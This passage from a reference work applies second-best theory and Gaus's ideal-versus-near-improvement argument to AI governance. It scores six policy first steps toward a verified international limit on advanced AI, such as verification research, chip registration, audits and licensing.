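Sen makes a similar point with a wine drinker who prefers either red or white wine to a mixture of the two. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, adapt a medical example from Estlund. A doctor prescribes pill A for a critical heart condition and pill B to reduce pill A's debilitating side effects. If the pharmacy has only one of the pills, taking it may not be a good idea, even though one pill is closer to the prescription than none. Estlund's "fallacy of approximation" is the inference that, because a complete set of conditions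 is valuable, having more of them is always better than having fewer.

A limit on AI without verification can be like taking pill A without pill B. Suppose that if everyone obeyed the limit, it would prevent 100 units of harm and the public would lose 40 units of benefits. Without verification, only careful developers obey it. The public then loses 20 units of benefits, but the limit prevents only 10 units of harm because the most reckless developers carry on. Verification without a limit provides 5 units of benefit because it helps enforce export controls.

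| | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 60 | −10 |
| **No limit** | 5 | 0 |

The limit and verification are each half of the full package, but adopting only the limit is worse than doing nothing, while adopting only verification is slightly better. This is a good reason to work on verification first. In Gan's simulation, a cap on the leading country alone raised the overall risk of catastrophe, but the same comparison shows why that result isn't necessarily an argument against a cap that binds everyone.

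But if the careful developers also had the most dangerous systems, their restraint alone might prevent 50 units of harm, and the unverified limit would be worth 30. So a supporter of a national limit needs to know which developers pose the most danger.

### What the theorem does and doesn't rule out

Hammerton and Patra argue that people often misuse Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem to dismiss every attempt to approximate an ideal. The theorem is about quantities that vary smoothly, so it doesn't apply to choices between having something and not having it, such as those in the table above. The unverified limit is harmful simply because the two parts interact. Where parts don't interact, approximation can work well. In another of their examples, a patient needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. If the drops are out of stock, she should still use the rub.

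Approximation can also fail when a benefit depends on reaching a threshold. Hammerton and Patra imagine a government that adds $1,000 to a worker's retirement fund only if she pays in at least $1,000 herself. If she pays in $900, she comes close to the ideal contribution but gets nothing from the government. Inspections could have a similar threshold. If one hidden data centre is enough to train a dangerous system, inspecting 90% of the world's data centres may provide much less than 90% of the protection.

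Wiens argues that the theorem's warning applies only to obstacles that prevent the right balance between two goods. Political theorists often suggest that it applies to any obstacle to an ideal.

For an example with AI, suppose a government has $90 million to spend on verification research, chip tracking and inspectors. Each is useless without the others, so the government measures the value of its programme by multiplying the three amounts together. The best plan is to spend $30 million on each. Now compare two obstacles:

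- **A limit on one amount.** There are only enough qualified researchers to use $20 million. The government should split the rest equally, with $35 million each for tracking and inspectors. The ideal balance between those two hasn't changed.
- **A fixed balance.** The legislature insists on spending twice as much on tracking as on research. The best plan is now $40 million for tracking, $20 million for research and $30 million for inspectors.

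In the second case, the government could still split money equally between research and inspectors, as in the ideal plan, by spending $22.5 million on each and $45 million on tracking. But the programme would then be about 5% less valuable by its own measure. Holding one balance fixed has changed the best balance elsewhere, which is the theorem's surprising result. With the limit on research, by contrast, the government only needs to make the obvious adjustment.

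It also matters how we measure closeness to an ideal. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, suggests that if we describe an ideal by the basic goods it contains, the best achievable situation may well be the closest one. This assumes that the goods contribute to value independently and that more of each is always better. Measured by safety, for example, a secure telephone line might be closer to a treaty than a law that resembles half of one, because the line might provide some of the treaty's safety and the law none.

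So the theorem gives no general reason to ignore ideals. Southwood and Wiens note that the theorem is consistent with our sometimes having a duty to approximate an ideal, and *Assessing Ideal Theories* accepts that ideals can be appropriate targets for reform. But someone who proposes a partial version of an ideal has to show that the part works without the rest.

### Gaus's choice between the near and the distant

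In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus compares possible societies to points in a mountainous landscape, where similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher up. People can see the ground near them fairly well but know much less about distant peaks. If the way to the highest peak leads downhill, they have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an ideal they may have misjudged.

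In Gilabert's diagram, this makes the value of R uncertain, as well as the chance of reaching it. Suppose R is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Its average value is then 50, and if there is no risk of disaster, Q is better than S only if the chance of getting from Q to R is above 60%, compared with 20% before. If people at Q could find out R's value before moving there, the required chance would fall to 40%, because they could stay at Q if R turned out to be worthless.

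Gaus thinks that people who always give up nearby improvements to pursue an ideal are basing their choices on something they barely understand. Wiens also doubts that adopting ideals as long-term targets will lead us to the best outcomes we could achieve. One reply is that people who only make small improvements can get stuck at a point where no small change helps, even though a larger one would. The workers who campaigned for the vote would have achieved much less if they had only asked for slightly better pay.

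Gaus's argument is weaker for AI than for most political questions, because it assumes that we understand social arrangements close to our own. If AI systems keep improving quickly, no one knows what life will be like in ten years even under present policies. But his argument is still a good reason to prefer steps that are useful now and also lead toward the ideal, because they reduce the conflict between improving things now and pursuing the ideal.

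### Five criteria

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a first step. The list is this reference's own synthesis, not an established test.

1. How much good would the step do if no one ever reached the goal?
2. Which soft constraint does it loosen, and by how much?
3. How likely is someone to follow through by taking the next step?
4. Could the step lock in a bad arrangement or impose a serious moral cost?
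5. Will the option disappear if people wait?

Suppose the goal is a verified international limit on the most capable AI systems. The first four answers can be combined into a rough score for each step:

*Score = value alone + (help toward the goal × chance of follow-through) − lock-in and moral cost.*

The formula multiplies help by follow-through because loosening a constraint doesn't bring the goal closer if no one uses the opportunity. The fifth answer helps decide between steps with similar scores.

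The table below applies the criteria to six steps from the point of view of someone who thinks the limit would be very valuable. Value alone, help toward the goal, and lock-in and moral cost are each scored from 0 to 10. All the figures are judgments, not measurements, and exclude each step's financial cost.

| First step | Value alone | Help toward the goal | Chance of follow-through | Lock-in and moral cost | Does waiting close the option? |
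|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | 2–4 | 6–8 | 20–50% | 0–1 | Partly, since it takes years |
| **Chip registration** | 2–5 | 4–6 | 30–50% | 1–2 | Partly, as untracked chips spread |
| **US–China incident channel** | 3–5 | 1–3 | 20–40% | 0–1 | Unlikely soon, since both have agreed to it |
| **Mandatory audits** | 2–5 | 3–5 | 30–60% | 1–3 | Only if a weak federal law blocks stricter ones |
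| **Licensing statute** | 2–7 | 4–7 | 20–40% | 2–6 | Only if a disaster comes first |
| **Public information** | 1–2 | 1–4 | 10–40% | 0–2 | Unlikely |

**Verification research** gets the highest score for help because governments are unlikely to accept strict limits without it, and because cheaper monitoring lets a pause last longer in Gan's model. The research has some value even without strict limits, since the same tools could help enforce export controls or a milder agreement. The range for follow-through is wide because governments may never use the research for strict limits. The moral harm is low but not zero, since a device that monitors chip activity could also help a government spy on its citizens.

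**Chip registration** loosens a narrower technical constraint, because it doesn't show what the chips are doing. It would help stop smuggling even without a treaty, and officials could add inspections to it later. It would also give governments a list of everyone who owns powerful computers, which some governments would abuse.

**The incident channel** is valuable mainly because it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It might also reduce distrust a little, but governments could use the talks as an excuse for doing nothing else, as some have with nuclear disarmament. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to the channel, so the next step is to make it work.

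**Mandatory audits** loosen an institutional constraint by training auditors and developing tests that a licensing authority could use later. They could also catch dangerous faults now. But auditors paid by the developer may be too lenient, and a reassuring report can make people less careful. The history of American drug law suggests that later steps can follow the first, but slowly.

**A licensing statute** has the widest range of possible outcomes. It would help a lot in making a treaty work, because a country can't keep a treaty if it can't stop its own developers. It might also prevent a catastrophe even without a treaty. But there is no agreed standard for refusing a licence, and the wrong standard could block useful systems, protect the largest companies from competition, or let less careful developers abroad take the lead.

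**Public information** loosens a motivational constraint that is already fairly loose in the United States, where most people tell pollsters that they want AI safety rules. It could matter more if legislators underestimate that support. It could also reduce support for limits once people learn what they would lose. There is almost no moral objection to it if the information is honest, but there is a stronger one if campaigners leave out facts that don't suit them.

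### The order and how far to trust it

At the midpoint of each range, verification research scores 3 + (7 × 0.35) − 0.5, or about 5. The next table gives rounded scores for all six steps, including how they change for two kinds of reader who reject strict limits. The first thinks the limit would be worthless, so help toward it adds nothing to a step's score. The second thinks the limit would be as harmful as its supporters think it would be beneficial, so help toward it lowers the score.

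| First step | Limit very valuable | Limit worthless | Limit equally harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | 5 (2 to 8) | 2.5 (1 to 4) | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| **Chip registration** | 4 (1 to 7) | 2 (0 to 4) | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| **US–China incident channel** | 4 (2 to 6) | 3.5 (2 to 5) | 3 (1 to 5) |
| **Mandatory audits** | 3.5 (0 to 7) | 1.5 (−1 to 4) | −0.5 (−4 to 3) |
| **Licensing statute** | 2 (−3 to 8) | 0.5 (−4 to 5) | −1 (−7 to 4) |
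| **Public information** | 1 (−1 to 4) | 0.5 (−1 to 2) | 0 (−3 to 2) |

For a supporter of limits, verification research comes first. Registration and the incident channel tie for second, but registration should go before the channel because registration gets harder as untracked chips spread. Audits come next, then licensing and public information.

The ranges overlap too much to put much weight on the exact order. Verification research ranks above the channel only if its chance of follow-through is above about 23%, and a government that shelves research reports could easily fall below that. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years, and that a national licence would prevent it, could reasonably put licensing first. It is more certain that the first three steps are worth taking throughout their ranges, while the other three could do more harm than good.

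The licence has the highest middle value of the six. In this respect it resembles S in Gilabert's diagram, and verification research resembles Q. But a licence doesn't have to block the way to a treaty as S blocks the way to R. It ranks lower overall mainly because a bad licensing law could do a lot of damage. Audits could reduce that danger by showing which tests work before anyone has the power to refuse a licence, so it makes sense to start with audits.

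A low score also isn't always a reason to wait. Publishing honest information takes little money and no legislation, so a campaign group can do it while a government funds research. The scores measure what a step is worth once taken, so a campaigner also has to consider the chance of getting it adopted. If she has a 10% chance of winning a licensing law and a 50% chance of winning a research grant, the grant is a better use of her time even if the law would be worth four times as much.

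### Which steps survive disagreement about limits

The incident channel moves to first place for both kinds of reader who reject strict limits. It is also the only step whose entire range is above zero for all three readers. Most of its value comes from preventing misunderstandings between two nuclear powers, which people can want whatever they think about limits on AI.

Someone who thinks a treaty would be pointless still has a reason to support verification research and chip registration if she wants to know whether smugglers are sending chips abroad. Someone who thinks a treaty would be harmful has to weigh that benefit against the chance that these steps will make the treaty possible, and the two roughly cancel out. She might support a narrower version, such as a register that only customs officers can use for export controls. If she also thinks export controls are a mistake, she has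 almost no reason to support either step.

Audits are more divisive. An opponent of strict limits might welcome independent checks because they could show that many fears are exaggerated. She might also expect them to lead to licensing, which is one reason supporters like them. A law that ended the audits after five years unless the legislature renewed them might reassure her, but it would make follow-through less likely. The licence itself ranks last or near the bottom for both readers. The table probably rates it too highly, because an opponent of strict limits is likely to see a licence as one of those limits and give it a much lower value on its own.

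Informing the public is an unusual step because supporters and opponents of limits may each expect it to move opinion their way. Supporters expect people who understand the danger to favour limits, while opponents expect people who understand the drawbacks of limits to reject them. If both are confident, both can support giving voters accurate information about the dangers and the drawbacks.

### Comparison with expert surveys

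Two expert surveys partly check this order, but neither compares all six steps. *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025), by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, asked 53 specialists to assess 105 research areas. It can help a government decide which research to fund, but not whether to put research before audits or a register of chips.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a slightly older survey, is more relevant to choosing a first step. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective in each of the four areas of risk the survey covered.

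The experts therefore seem to favor audits more than their fourth place in the order above would suggest. This is partly because Uuk and colleagues asked which measures would reduce risk, not which would make a later treaty easier to reach, so their results bear mainly on an audit's value on its own. If the experts are right and that value is 5, the top of its range, the score for audits rises to 4.8, almost level with verification research.
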